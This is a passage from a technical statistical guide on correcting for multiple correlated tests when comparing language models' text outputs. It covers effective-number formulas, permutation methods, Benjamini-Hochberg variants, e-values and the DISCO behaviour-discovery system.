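The apology result (p = 0.010) would pass if the columns were identical but fail if their correlation were 0.9. Small disagreements between the wordings double the number of tests the correction has to cover. For two-sided tests, the correct number is slightly higher, about 6.4.

Rearranging Nyholt's formula explains its odd result. The formula equals *m* minus the sum of a hypothesis's squared correlations with all the others, averaged over the hypotheses. In the case of identical columns, each hypothesis has three other hypotheses identical to it, so the formula subtracts 3 from 12. With 20 groups of three identical hypotheses, it would subtract 2 from 60 and give 58, although the correct value is 20. Nyholt dealt with this by keeping only one of each set of perfectly correlated variants before applying the formula, which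 doesn't help with near-copies.

Applying the formula to each group separately and adding the results gives 3 × 1.57 = 4.7 at a correlation of 0.9. This estimate is too low, and correcting with it would raise the family-wise error rate to about 6%.

A better estimate reduces the number of texts needed by a smaller proportion than it reduces the number of tests. To keep an 80% chance of detecting a given difference, an analyst who corrects for six tests instead of 12 needs about 13% fewer texts, and one who corrects for only three needs about 27% fewer.

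### Comparisons with permutation and direct calculation

The published comparisons described here use genetic or simulated data, and none includes hypotheses written by a language model. Their results may not apply to such hypotheses, because correlation between genetic variants tends to fade with distance along a chromosome, while paraphrases form tight groups that may be only weakly correlated with each other.

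The closest match to grouped paraphrases is a simulated example in *Is the familywise error rate in genomics controlled by methods based on…?* by Halle, Djurovic and colleagues (2016). It has 1,000 two-sided tests in 100 unrelated groups of ten, with correlations of 0.7 within each group. The researchers also used the correlations between 1,000 neighbouring variants measured in 1,568 people. In both cases they calculated the family-wise error rate from the joint normal distribution of the test statistics, with a target of 5%.

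| | Simulated groups: effective number | Error rate | Real variants: effective number | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nyholt, all tests together | 996 | 4.0% | 994 | 3.5% |
| Nyholt, group by group | 559 | 6.9% | not tried | not tried |
| Li-Ji | 400 | 9.3% | 424 | 7.8% |
| Galwey | 582 | 6.6% | 397 | 8.3% |
| Gao | 984 | 4.0% | 615 | 5.7% |
| Correct value | about 800 | 5% | 702 | 5% |

The Li-Ji and Galwey methods were too lenient on both sets of correlations, while the Gao method was too strict on one and too lenient on the other. The good results for Li-Ji and Galwey in the 12-hypothesis example were therefore partly luck.

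Cinar and Viechtbauer (2022) ran a much larger test in *A Comparison of Methods for Gene-Based Testing That Account for Linkage Disequilibrium*. For each of 30,910 genes, they randomly labelled 102 people as cases or controls 1,000 times and tested every variant in the gene. Bonferroni with the Li-Ji number had the intended average error rate of 5%, but the rate was well above 5% for some genes. The average is therefore limited reassurance for an analyst, who has only one set of hypotheses. Cinar and Viechtbauer also inserted the effective numbers from the four formulas into Fisher's method for combining p-values, but none brought its average error rate close enough to 5%.

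The choice of formula can determine whether a result counts as significant. In one real example, a gene with 23 variants was tested for a link to depression scores in 982 adolescents. The corrected p-value for the gene was 0.068 with plain Bonferroni, 0.060 with Nyholt, 0.054 with Gao, 0.045 with Li-Ji and 0.039 with Galwey. Simulating the correlated tests gave 0.052. At a threshold of 0.05, Li-Ji and Galwey would have produced a discovery that the simulation did not support.

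Other evaluations are more favourable. Galwey combined the tests within each of 2,000 genes, using 726 people with Alzheimer's disease and 707 without. The corrected p-values had a correlation of 0.990 with those from permutation. This shows that the formula ranks genes in nearly the right order, but not that the p-values are the right size, because p-values that were all half the correct size would have a correlation of 1. *Estimating Genome-Wide Significance for Whole-Genome Sequencing Studies* reports that the Li-Ji formula agreed well with simulations for tests that combine many variants in a stretch of DNA.

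In *So Many Correlated Tests, So Little Time!*, Conneely and Boehnke (2007) cite simulations of Nyholt's method in which the error rate ranged from under 3% to over 7%, against a target of 5%. They argue that a single number cannot represent a whole correlation matrix, and that the right correction also depends on the joint distribution of the test statistics. They instead calculate the corrected p-value directly from that distribution, which existing software can do for up to 1,000 tests.

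The largest failure came from a different eigenvalue formula, designed to detect population structure. Dudbridge and Gusnanto (2008) applied it to about 359,000 variants in *Estimation of significance thresholds for genomewide association scans*. The formula gave an effective number of 33,279, whereas permutation gave 227,838. Correcting for the lower number would have raised the family-wise error rate from 5% to roughly 30%.

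#### eigenMT

eigenMT is a program for studies that test whether genetic variants near a gene affect how active the gene is. It estimates an effective number of variants for each gene from the eigenvalues and uses that number in a Bonferroni correction. Davis, Fresard and colleagues (2015) introduced it in *An Efficient Multiple-Testing Adjustment for eQTL Studies that Accounts for Linkage Disequilibrium between Variants*. They report that it ran over 500 times faster than permutation and that its corrected p-values were close to the permutation results. A later comparison on data from many human tissues, in *ClipperQTL*, found that eigenMT identified fewer genes than a permutation method did, which suggests that it is somewhat too strict.

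These formulas became popular because they are fast. That matters much less for text hypotheses, because a permutation test is also fast and doesn't need an effective number. The formulas are still useful for planning a sample size or describing how much a list of proposals overlaps.

### The number depends on the significance level

The same tests can have different effective numbers at different thresholds, so no formula based only on the correlation matrix can be correct at every threshold. The table shows this for the 12 hypotheses with correlations of 0.9 within each group.

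| Threshold for each one-sided test | Chance of at least one false discovery | Effective number |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 24% | 5.4 |
| 0.0083 | 5% | 6.1 |
| 0.0013 | 0.9% | 6.8 |
| 0.00023 | 0.17% | 7.4 |

When one wording has an extreme result by chance, a near-copy is likely to have a large result too, but is less likely to pass the same extreme threshold. Near-copies therefore behave more like separate tests as the threshold becomes stricter. All four formulas give the same estimate at every family-wise error rate, so an estimate that works at 5% may be too lenient at 0.1%.

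Dudbridge and Gusnanto checked whether one effective number *M* works at every significance threshold. If it did, the smallest p-value in shuffled data would be at or below any threshold *t* with probability 1 − (1 − *t*)^*M*. They fitted a curve with one extra parameter to the smallest p-values from 10,000 shuffles. The parameter would be 1 if a single number fit perfectly, and they estimated it at 0.97. They could reject an exact fit but concluded that the effective number is a useful approximation.

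### Jumps, cutoffs and uneven groups

The Li-Ji result can change abruptly when an eigenvalue crosses a whole number. Since the eigenvalues add up to *m*, the formula amounts to starting with *m* and subtracting 1 for each whole unit beyond the first in every eigenvalue. An eigenvalue of 3.7 leads to a subtraction of 2, and so does one of 3.01. The result for the 12 hypotheses can take only four values:

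| Correlation inside each group | Li-Ji |
|---|---|
| Below 0.33 | 12 |
| 0.34 to 0.66 | 9 |
| 0.67 to just below 1 | 6 |
| Exactly 1 | 3 |

The jump at two-thirds is awkward because a correlation of about 0.67 is realistic. In the earlier example of annotation errors, perfect paraphrases true of 20% of texts had about that correlation. The Li-Ji formula gives 9 at 0.66 and 6 at 0.67, although the correct value is about 9.2. Using 6 with the Šidák threshold would produce a family-wise error rate of about 7.4%. Galwey's formula has no such jumps and gives 9.0 here.

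Gao's formula is sensitive to the share of variation that the eigenvalues have to cover. At 99.5% it counts all 12 hypotheses with correlations of 0.9, but at 90% it would count only three, which would raise the error rate to about 9.5%. The formula doesn't connect this share to the desired error rate. Some researchers use 90%, as in *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans*, a study of interventions meant to slow ageing.

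Galwey's formula underestimates the effective number of tests when groups differ greatly in size, which is common when a proposer repeats its most obvious finding. In the earlier example with 29 strings, one claim has ten wordings and 19 other claims have one each. If the ten columns are identical and the rest are unrelated, the correct value is 20. The eigenvalues are 10 and nineteen 1s, so Galwey's formula gives (3.16 + 19)²/29 = 16.9. If all 20 claims were false, correcting for 16.9 tests would give a family-wise error rate of about 5.9%. Li-Ji and Gao both give 20, and Nyholt gives 25.9.

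### When there are few texts

In a sample, even unrelated columns show some correlation by chance, and the formulas count it as real overlap. With 60 unrelated predicates checked on only 100 texts, the eigenvalues would range from about 0.05 to 3.1 instead of all being 1. The Li-Ji and Galwey estimates would both fall from 60 to about 51, making the correction too lenient. With 400 texts, Galwey would give about 58 and Li-Ji 60.

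A correlation matrix calculated from *n* texts has at most *n* − 1 eigenvalues above zero, so Gao's formula cannot give more than 39 for predicates checked on 40 texts, even if there are 60 unrelated predicates.

Davis and colleagues addressed this problem in eigenMT by using a regularised estimate of the correlation matrix, which reduces the effect of chance correlations. An analyst can roughly gauge the problem by shuffling each column of the annotation matrix separately, which removes all real correlation, and applying the formula again. If the result is far below *m*, there are too few texts for the estimate to be reliable.

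Rare predicates cause a different error. If a predicate is true of only three texts in total across two collections of equal size, the one-sided p-value is about 0.125 even when all three come from model A, so the predicate cannot pass a threshold of 0.05. It still adds about 1 to the effective number of tests if it is unrelated to the others. Removing such predicates before testing, based on their total frequency and without looking at the labels, avoids this increase.

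### Using the number with false discovery rates

Replacing *m* with the effective number in the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure can make its errors worse, because the copies are removed from the number of tests but still counted in the rank. In the 29-string example, the doubtful hypothesis (p = 0.012) had rank 11 and a limit of 0.038. Replacing 29 with the correct effective number of 20 raises the limit to 0.055.

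Geneticists usually apply the two corrections at different levels. In *Power, false discovery rate and Winner's Curse in eQTL studies*, Huang, Ritchie and colleagues simulated studies of gene activity. When they applied false discovery rate control to all the tests together, the share of false discoveries among the reported genes was much too high. Only procedures with separate steps kept it at the intended level. These correct the p-values within each gene, then correct the smallest resulting value from each gene across genes. Kanduri and colleagues saw similar inflation when they pooled the tests in real gene-activity data with shuffled values.

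The within-gene step can use an effective number of tests. *Cell-type-resolved genetic variation shapes inflammatory bowel disease risk* applies eigenMT within each gene and then Benjamini-Hochberg across genes. For text hypotheses, duplicate groups formed before testing would replace genes. In the 29-string example, the group of ten identical columns has an effective number of 1, so its p-value does not change, and the doubtful hypothesis fails, as it did earlier with 20 groups.

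The error rate across groups is only as reliable as the p-values for the groups. For three wordings with p-values of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03 and correlations of 0.9, Galwey's effective number is 1.8, so the group's p-value is 1.8 × 0.01 = 0.018. The Simes method gave 0.03 for the same p-values. Galwey's method is an approximation with no general guarantee, so the Simes p-value is the safer input to Benjamini-Hochberg.

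## Corrections that stay valid when tests are correlated

An effective number of tests summarizes all the correlations in one number, and an error in that number changes the error rate. An analyst can control the family-wise error rate without it by repeatedly shuffling the labels and measuring how often the correlated tests produce a false discovery. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure controls the false discovery rate under some patterns of correlation, and stricter procedures control it under any pattern.

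### The Westfall-Young permutation method

Westfall and Young described the standard permutation method for correlated tests in 1993. It requires the labels and an annotation matrix that covers the same texts for every hypothesis.

1. Calculate a statistic for every predicate, such as the gap between the collections in standard errors.
2. Shuffle the labels among the texts and leave the annotation matrix as it is.
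3. Recalculate all the statistics and record only the largest.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 many times, for example 10,000.
5. Take the 95th percentile of the recorded values as the cutoff, and report every predicate whose real statistic exceeds it.

A false discovery occurs only if the statistic for some true null hypothesis exceeds the cutoff. In shuffled data, where every null hypothesis is true, the largest statistic exceeds the cutoff 5% of the time. Shuffling leaves each row of 0s and 1s intact, so predicates that occur together still occur together, and the cutoff reflects their correlations.

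The table shows the approximate cutoffs for the earlier example of 12 hypotheses in three groups of four. The apology result, at 2.31 standard errors, passes only if the wordings in each group have identical columns.

| Correlation inside each group | Cutoff in standard errors |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2.12 |
| 0.9 | 2.40 |
| 0 | 2.63 |

The shuffles also give each predicate a corrected p-value, which is the share of shuffles whose largest statistic is at least as big as the predicate's real statistic. The real data counts as one extra shuffle. At a correlation of 0.9, the apology result has a corrected p-value of about 0.06.

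An exact copy of a predicate has the same statistic as the original in every shuffle, so it never changes the largest value and doesn't make the correction stricter. Close paraphrases make it only slightly stricter. An analyst who uses this method can therefore test every wording and merge duplicates afterwards.

The method needs no new calls to a language model. With 60 predicates and 400 texts, 10,000 shuffles require about 240 million multiplications and additions, which a laptop can do in a few seconds.

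#### Rare predicates

Standard errors don't put common and rare predicates on quite the same scale. If a predicate is true of eight texts in 400 and all eight come from model A, the gap is 2.86 standard errors. The normal approximation gives a p-value of 0.002, but the exact probability is 0.0036. Recording the smallest p-value in each shuffle, instead of the largest statistic, avoids this problem if the p-values come from an exact test. A predicate that is true of only three texts then has almost no effect on the cutoff, whereas it would add about 1 to an effective number of tests.

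*Asymptotic optimality of the Westfall–Young permutation procedure for multiple testing under dependence* (Meinshausen, Maathuis and Bühlmann, 2011) compares this smallest-p-value version with an ideal procedure that would require knowing which null hypotheses are true and how their tests depend on one another. When the tests form many independent blocks and few effects are real, the method's threshold approaches the ideal one as the number of tests grows. No other method that applies a single threshold to all the tests could then do noticeably better without further assumptions. The proof requires blocks much smaller than the square root of the number of blocks, so it wouldn't cover 20 groups of ten paraphrases each. This restriction applies only to the claim about power, because the error guarantee doesn't depend on block size.

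#### The step-down version

The basic cutoff protects against errors in all the hypotheses, including those that are clearly true. The step-down version removes the predicates that pass, finds a new cutoff from the remaining columns, and repeats until no more pass. If ten of 20 unrelated hypotheses pass in the first round, the p-value threshold for the other ten rises from 0.0026 to 0.0051. The program can reuse the same shuffles in every round if it stores all the statistics.

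This extra leniency doesn't raise the family-wise error rate. Until the first false discovery, the procedure has removed only real effects, so the threshold still accounts for every true null hypothesis. The gain is small when few effects are real. In the 29-string example, removing the ten wordings of the true hypothesis raises the threshold only from 0.0026 to 0.0027, and the doubtful hypothesis (p = 0.012) is still not significant.

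#### Conditions

Shuffling makes every null hypothesis true, whereas in real data some of the claims hold. The family-wise guarantee still applies under *subset pivotality*, meaning that the p-values for the true null hypotheses have the same joint distribution whether or not the other null hypotheses are true. Meinshausen and colleagues give an example of this condition in which categories are compared between groups and each p-value is calculated from the labels and one column.

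If two predicates are equally common in both collections but occur together in only one, shuffling mixes the two patterns. The mixture has about the right correlation in large samples when each collection has the same number of texts, but with 300 texts from one and 100 from the other, it gives too much weight to the larger collection's pattern. Paraphrases rarely cause this problem because they occur together in both collections.

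The labels must also be interchangeable when the null hypotheses are true. If model A received more complaints than model B, it may apologise more often just because of that imbalance. Shuffling labels separately within complaints and within other prompts, and comparing the models within each type, removes the effect of the imbalance. Simple shuffling is unsuitable if the analysis adjusts for a continuous variable such as prompt length, because it breaks the link between the label and that variable. For regression models, *High-dimensional simultaneous inference with the bootstrap* (2016) applies the Westfall-Young idea to resampled data instead, and finds it less conservative than Bonferroni or Šidák because it accounts for the dependence.

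#### When to shuffle whole prompts or conversations

Answers to the same prompt tend to resemble each other, as do messages in the same conversation. Shuffling them individually treats them as independent. Suppose each model's 200 answers are ten answers to each of 20 prompts, and the two models get different prompts. Suppose also that two answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.3 for "contains an apology". The variance of the gap is then 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7 times as large as for independent answers, and its standard error rises from 0.043 to 0.083. The observed gap of 0.10 is then only 1.2 standard errors, with a p-value of about 0.12. If the analyst shuffled individual answers, a test at 0.05 would have a false discovery rate of about 20% when no difference exists, even with only one hypothesis.

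The remedy is to shuffle the labels of whole prompts, so that all ten answers to a prompt get the same label. The analyst should also keep texts from the same conversation or author together. If both models answer the same prompts, the analyst should decide at random, for each prompt, whether to swap the two models' sets of answers.

Larger units leave fewer possible shuffles. With three conversations from each model there are only 20 ways to assign the labels, so no one-sided p-value can be below 0.05, however many messages the conversations contain.

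### Testing thousands of correlated concepts

*Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (Carlson, 2025) applied a related method to open-ended survey answers and other texts. The annotation matrix came from a *sparse autoencoder*, a tool that separates a language model's internal activity into thousands of features, each meant to represent one concept. A cell contained a 1 if the feature was active anywhere in the text. A language model described the concepts only after the tests.

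In one experiment, some respondents read an expert's account that blamed inflation on pent-up demand, and all later explained inflation in their own words. The data covered 758 people and 5,420 concepts. Carlson rejected Benjamini-Hochberg because concepts can depend on each other in complicated ways, and instead used Romano and Wolf's step-down procedure with a *multiplier bootstrap*. In each round, the bootstrap draws one random weight per respondent and multiplies that person's deviations from the average on all the concepts by it. This preserves the correlations, as shuffling does, but also works with regression models that adjust for other variables. The bootstrap's guarantee holds in large samples, whereas a permutation test can be exact in small ones.

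At a family-wise error rate of 5%, the procedure made 106 discoveries and Bonferroni made 97. The gain could be this small even if the concepts overlapped substantially, because the Bonferroni cutoff changes little with the number of tests. With 5,420 two-sided tests, it is about 4.43 standard errors, and halving the number of tests would lower it only to 4.28.

Allowing a few errors made more difference. When Carlson controlled the probability of five or more false discoveries at 5%, the count rose to 162. This helps less when a list contains many duplicates. If every concept came in five identical copies, the fifth-largest statistic would always equal the largest, so tolerating four errors would gain nothing.

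Discoveries that passed the correction could still be near-duplicates. In another survey, people explained why a stranger had joined a political campaign, and some had learned that the stranger read a newspaper article before joining. All five discoveries at the 5% family-wise error rate were about citing, reading or being persuaded by an article. Carlson grouped similar descriptions by their embeddings only to shorten the charts, so the totals of 106 and 162 include near-duplicates.

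#### Limiting the false share in a single list

Carlson's paper also covers a guarantee that there is a 95% chance that at most 10% of the discoveries are false, which suits correlated tests better than a guarantee about the average. An analyst can start with a list that has a 95% chance of containing no false discoveries and add the next-strongest hypotheses. In the worst case, all the additions are false, so the list of 106 discoveries would allow 11 additions (11/117 is 9.4%). The list of 162 may already contain four errors, so it would allow 13, for a total of 175 with at most 17 false. A list of ten would allow one addition.

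### When Benjamini-Hochberg is valid

The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is valid under a form of positive dependence called *PRDS*. The definition concerns statements about the p-values that stay true when some of them increase, such as "at most three are below 0.01". For each true null hypothesis, the probability of any such statement must not fall as that hypothesis's p-value rises.

This matters because the procedure's limits depend on how many hypotheses pass. Under negative dependence, a true null may get a very small p-value when few other hypotheses pass, so that one false discovery is a large share of the list. It may also get a moderately small p-value when many others pass, and the limit is then loose enough for it to pass too. Positive dependence prevents this combination.

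One-sided tests with normally distributed statistics satisfy PRDS if no true null hypothesis has a negative correlation with any other hypothesis, as *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* (2026) states. Two real effects may therefore be negatively correlated with each other. But an analyst doesn't know which null hypotheses are true, and *Asymptotic control of FWER under Gaussian assumption* (2020) notes that there is no clear property to check for PRDS in general. A table of correlations within each collection at least reveals obvious violations.

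#### Mutually exclusive predicates

Predicates that exclude one another are negatively correlated. If every answer is positive, negative or neutral in tone, and each tone is equally common, any two of the three columns have a phi of −0.5. A pipeline that generates hypotheses in both directions, as D5 does, can produce a correlation of −1, for example between "model A apologises more often" and "model B apologises more often" when both are tested on the same texts.

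The harm is often small. For two true null hypotheses tested at 10% with normal statistics, a negative correlation adds less than 0.25 percentage points to the false discovery rate, and a correlation of exactly −1 adds nothing. For larger families of hypotheses, *How Much Can Gaussian Dependence Inflate the Benjamini-Hochberg Procedure's FDR?* constructs one-sided tests for which the ratio of the actual rate to the target grows without bound as the target becomes stricter. These worst cases do not show what happens in a typical list of text hypotheses.

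#### Two-sided tests

When one statistic is unusually high, positively correlated statistics tend to be high and negatively correlated ones low. A two-sided test can give a small p-value in either case, so the sign of the correlation matters less than in one-sided tests. Statisticians long suspected that Benjamini-Hochberg controls the false discovery rate for two-sided normal tests under any correlation. Reiner-Benaim supported this in 2007 with partial proofs and simulations, evidence that Benjamini called "simutheoretical" in 2010.

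Two papers from July 2026 disproved the conjecture. In *The Benjamini–Hochberg Procedure Can Fail to Control the FDR* (2026), a hidden factor influences both the real effects and the true null hypotheses. At certain values of the factor, more real effects pass, which loosens the rejection thresholds, and the null statistics are also more likely to be extreme in one direction or the other. This counterexample rules out a general guarantee, but it needs carefully tuned correlations and effect sizes, so it doesn't show that ordinary analyses go badly wrong.

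PRDS is sufficient for control but not necessary. For example, Zhang's proof for the Simes method, described in the section on grouping, covers some sets of three two-sided tests that violate PRDS. Analysts can also avoid most two-sided tests, because a proposed hypothesis such as "model A apologises more often" already has a direction.

### The Benjamini-Yekutieli correction

Benjamini and Yekutieli also gave a version of the Benjamini-Hochberg procedure that is valid under any dependence between the tests. It divides the target *q* by 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*m* and then runs the procedure as usual. For 40 tests the divisor is 4.28, so a target of 10% becomes 2.3%.

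Bonferroni at 10% also keeps the false discovery rate at or below 10% under any dependence, because the false discovery proportion is at most 1, and is zero unless a false discovery occurs. With 40 tests, its threshold is 0.0025 for every hypothesis. The Benjamini-Yekutieli threshold is 0.0006 at rank 1 and first exceeds 0.0025 at rank 5. An analyst who expects fewer than five discoveries would therefore do better with Bonferroni, which also has the stronger guarantee.

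For the 21 hypotheses that people checked in the D5 study, the divisor is 3.65. The limit at rank 8 is 0.010, so "involves physical activity" (p = 0.0049) passes, although it narrowly failed under Bonferroni. The limit at rank 12 is 0.016, so "contains business keywords" (p = 0.0289) no longer passes.

Corrections that stay valid under dependence can still count one finding several times. In the 29-string example, ten wordings of the true hypothesis raise the Benjamini-Yekutieli limit for the second hypothesis to 0.0096. With one wording and 20 hypotheses in total, its limit at rank 2 would be 0.0028. A doubtful hypothesis with p = 0.005 would pass only because of the paraphrases.

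### E-values and the e-BH procedure

An *e-value* is a non-negative measure of evidence against a null hypothesis whose expected value is at most 1 if the null is true. Larger values are stronger evidence. An e-value can be interpreted as the money a gambler would hold after starting with $1 and betting against the null at odds that are fair or unfavourable to the gambler if the null is true.

Suppose models A and B answer a set of unrelated prompts, and the analyst looks only at prompts where exactly one answer contains an apology. If A is no more likely to apologise than B, the apology should come from A at most half the time. The analyst starts with a score of 1, multiplies it by 1.4 whenever the apology comes from A, and multiplies it by 0.6 whenever it comes from B. Under this null hypothesis, the average multiplier is at most (1.4 + 0.6)/2 = 1, so the score is an e-value. If 35 of 50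 apologies come from A, the score is 1.4^35 × 0.6^15, or about 61.

The probability that an e-value reaches 1/α under the null hypothesis is at most α, so an e-value of 61 is at least as convincing as a p-value of 1/61, or 0.016. The ordinary p-value for 35 out of 50 is 0.0033, so the e-value is somewhat weaker evidence. But with an e-value, the analyst can check the score after every prompt and stop at any time, which would invalidate an ordinary p-value.

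#### The e-BH rule

Wang and Ramdas introduced the *e-BH procedure* in 2022. It sorts the *m* e-values from largest to smallest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*-th e-value is at least *m*/(*k* × *q*), where *q* is the target false discovery rate. It then reports the top *k* hypotheses as discoveries. With 40 hypotheses and a target of 10%, a single discovery needs an e-value of at least 400, while ten discoveries need e-values of at least 40 each.

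The guarantee holds under any dependence between the tests. If the procedure reports *k* hypotheses, each true null among them adds 1/*k* to the false discovery proportion. Its e-value is at least *m*/(*k* × *q*), so 1/*k* is at most *q*/*m* times that e-value. The proportion is therefore at most *q*/*m* times the sum of the e-values for all the true nulls. The expected value of a sum equals the sum of the expected values, even when the terms are dependent. There are at most *m* true nulls, and each one's e-value has an expected value of at most 1, so the false discovery rate is at most *q*.

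#### Converting p-values

An analyst who has only a p-value *p* can convert it to the e-value κ × *p*^(κ − 1), with κ between 0 and 1 fixed in advance, but the conversion reduces statistical power. The table compares the requirements for 40 hypotheses at 10%, using κ = 0.1 in the last column.

| Number of discoveries | e-value needed | Benjamini-Hochberg limit for p | Benjamini-Yekutieli limit for p | p-value that converts to the needed e-value |
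|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0.0025 | 0.0006 | 0.0001 |
| 5 | 80 | 0.0125 | 0.0029 | 0.0006 |
| 10 | 40 | 0.025 | 0.0058 | 0.0013 |
| 20 | 20 | 0.05 | 0.012 | 0.0028 |

For a single analysis of a finished annotation matrix, converting p-values to e-values is therefore stricter than Benjamini-Yekutieli in every row. A *boosted* version of e-BH recovers some power by multiplying the e-values by a factor calculated from their known distribution under the null hypothesis.

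E-values are more useful when evidence arrives in batches. Each batch of new texts gives an e-value, and the product of these e-values is also an e-value. With κ = 0.5, batches with p-values of 0.04, 0.03 and 0.02 have e-values of 2.5, 2.9 and 3.5, and a product of about 26. Multiplying e-values for paraphrases tested on the same texts would count the same evidence repeatedly, but their average is a valid e-value whatever their correlations. Three wordings with e-values of 30, 60 and 90 give their group an e-value of 60, and the group can enter e-BH as one hypothesis.

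### DISCO

DISCO, the Google DeepMind system introduced earlier, uses e-values to search for patterns in a model's behaviour while it is still testing them. A run has a fixed budget, such as 900 prompts in rounds of 30. In each round, the system takes these steps:

1. A language model chooses an existing hypothesis to test further, or proposes a new one.
2. For a new hypothesis, an agent fixes the statistical test, its direction and the baseline rate before seeing any answers.
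3. A separate model call writes new prompts for that hypothesis.
4. The target model answers, an automatic rater checks the answers, and the test gives a p-value.
5. The system converts the p-value to an e-value and multiplies the hypothesis's running total by it.

In the experiments with real models, DISCO stopped testing a hypothesis once its total reached 50, fell below 0.99, or included three rounds of evidence. After the last round, DISCO applies boosted e-BH to all the hypotheses it tested.

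Ordinary e-BH requires a maximum number of hypotheses to be set before the search starts. With 900 prompts in rounds of 30, the maximum is 30. If the search tests only 15, using 30 in the formula doubles the e-value needed for a discovery. DISCO uses the actual number tested. Because this number could depend on chance results, Madras and colleagues restrict the information given to the model that chooses hypotheses. It receives only a rating of the evidence for a hypothesis as weak, moderate or strong, not the answers or the exact e-values. A variant without this restriction has a different, sometimes looser, error bound.

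The proof also assumes that the p-values have a known distribution under the null hypothesis and that each answer depends only on its prompt. A fixed model without memory meets the second assumption, but an analysis that keeps reusing one annotation matrix does not, because DISCO needs new evidence in each round.

The 10% limit in the experiments holds provided that no false hypothesis reaches a total of 50. The calculated bound on the chance that one does averaged 4.1% on text tasks and 2.3% on image tasks. Adding this bound to the 10% limit gives overall limits of about 14% and 12%.

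#### Estimating errors by replication

Madras and colleagues used their retests on 100 new prompts to estimate each method's false discovery rate. Their main estimate doubles the share of discoveries with a retest p-value above 0.5, because about half of false discoveries should fall there and real ones rarely do. If three of 20 discoveries have such p-values, the estimated false share is 6/20, or 30%. Counting every discovery with a retest p-value above 0.05 as false would wrongly include some weak but real effects.

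The text tasks were to determine when a model writes longer recipes in French than in English, and when it answers disputed questions without hedging. The table gives averages per run. The first five methods rely on prompting and do no statistical testing.

| Method | Discoveries | Passed the retest | Estimated false discovery rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the model about itself | 7.5 | 1.0 | 93% |
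| Spread prompts over fixed categories | 6.0 | 1.3 | 70% |
| Repeat prompts in fewer categories | 7.5 | 2.2 | 63% |
| Adapt prompts to earlier answers | 7.5 | 3.1 | 45% |
| Investigator agent with a research log | 7.5 | 4.0 | 27% |
| Investigator agent, then e-BH | 3.2 | 3.0 | 2% |
| BUW-EBH | 4.7 | 4.4 | 1% |
| DISCO | 7.4 | 7.1 | Below 1% |

Adding e-BH to the prompting methods reduced their true discoveries by 36% on average across the text and image tasks. The drop probably comes partly from the strict threshold and partly from searching fewer prompts for patterns, since these versions reserved half of them for the tests.

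In practice, e-BH did not always keep the false discovery rate below its target. On an image task about whether a model draws people as right-handed, self-report followed by e-BH had an estimated false discovery rate of 29%, against a target of 10%. Madras and colleagues suspect that some of the hypotheses were not properly testable. The e-BH guarantee holds under any dependence between e-values, but only if the tests themselves are valid.

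BUW-EBH, the closest alternative to DISCO, also chooses hypotheses adaptively but uses the maximum number of hypotheses in e-BH instead of the actual number. DISCO produced 7.1 verified findings and BUW-EBH produced 4.4, which suggests that using the actual number helps. But DISCO's advantage depended on the model running the search. When GPT-4o ran the recipe task, DISCO averaged 3.1 verified findings, and repeated prompting followed by e-BH averaged 3.2. A method that stopped at a fixed e-value for each hypothesis, without controlling the false discovery rate, produced 7.9 verified findings on the text tasks with an estimated error rate of 1%. It exceeded its target error rate in a simulation where false hypotheses were more common.

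#### Near-duplicates in the results

DISCO's instructions discourage trivial variations but encourage the proposer to look for the same underlying pattern in other domains. The appendices don't describe any step that merges duplicates before or after e-BH, so the 7.1 findings may include several versions of one behaviour.

In the right-handedness task, DISCO averaged 13.2 verified findings from only 20 rounds of prompts. A general tendency to draw right-handed people could make a separate hypothesis true for each sport or household task.

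The e-BH rule can also favour related hypotheses. With 20 hypotheses at the 10% level, and ignoring boosting and other adjustments, a single discovery needs an e-value of 200, but four discoveries need only 50 each. DISCO stops testing a hypothesis once its e-value reaches 50, so four versions of one behaviour could all pass with evidence that would be too weak for a single finding.

The simulation with known behaviours gives better evidence that DISCO finds more distinct behaviours, because finding the same behaviour repeatedly does not raise the coverage score. DISCO covered more behaviours than BUW-EBH, although both missed most of them in a deliberately difficult search.

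## Testing hypotheses that are logically related

Some hypotheses are logically related as well as correlated, so that the truth of one null hypothesis determines whether another is true. An analyst who knows of such a relation can sometimes use a less strict threshold. However, the relation must hold between the null hypotheses, and one predicate entailing another does not guarantee that.

### Entailment between predicates is not enough

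Every text that politely mentions a refund also mentions a refund, so the narrow predicate entails the broad one. But a difference between models in the narrow predicate need not appear in the broad one. Suppose an analyst has 1,000 answers from each model, and every mention of a refund is either polite or rude. If one model has more polite mentions and the other has equally many more rude ones, both models mention refunds at the same rate.

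| Predicate | Model A | Model B | Two-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| mentions a refund politely | 20% | 15% | 0.003 |
| mentions a refund rudely | 10% | 15% | 0.0007 |
| mentions a refund | 30% | 30% | 1 |

The models differ on both narrow predicates but not on the broad one, so an analyst who tested only the broad predicate would miss both differences. An analyst who found the difference on the polite predicate and then reported, without testing it, that model A mentions refunds more often would be making a false claim.

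The broad difference is the sum of the two narrow ones, here +5 and −5 points. If neither narrow rate differs, the broad rate can't differ either, so a real difference in the broad rate means that at least one narrow rate differs, though it doesn't show which. After recognising that one wording entails another, as described in the section on deciding whether hypotheses match, the analyst still has to write out the null hypotheses and work out which of them can be true together.

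### Nested thresholds and negations

The claim "model A apologises in at least 20% of its answers" has the null hypothesis that the true rate is below 20%. The claim "in at least 40%" has the null hypothesis that the rate is below 40%, which is implied by the first null hypothesis. The analyst can test the 20%, 40% and 60% claims in that order, each at the full 0.05 level, and stop at the first test that does not reject its null hypothesis.

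This *fixed-order* procedure needs no further correction because any false discovery requires rejecting the first true null hypothesis in the order, which is tested at 0.05. Suppose 94 of 200 answers (47%) contain an apology. That rate is 2.0 standard errors above 40%, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.022, so the 40% claim passes, though it would have failed a Bonferroni limit of 0.05/3 = 0.0167. The analyst could also calculate a one-sided 95% lower confidence limit, here about 41%, and claim that the true rate exceeds every threshold below that limit.

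Fixed-order testing is also valid for unrelated hypotheses if the analyst chooses the order without looking at the test data. But an early failure would then prevent every later hypothesis from being tested, however strong its evidence. Nested thresholds avoid this problem because data that cannot establish the 20% threshold could not have established the 40% one either.

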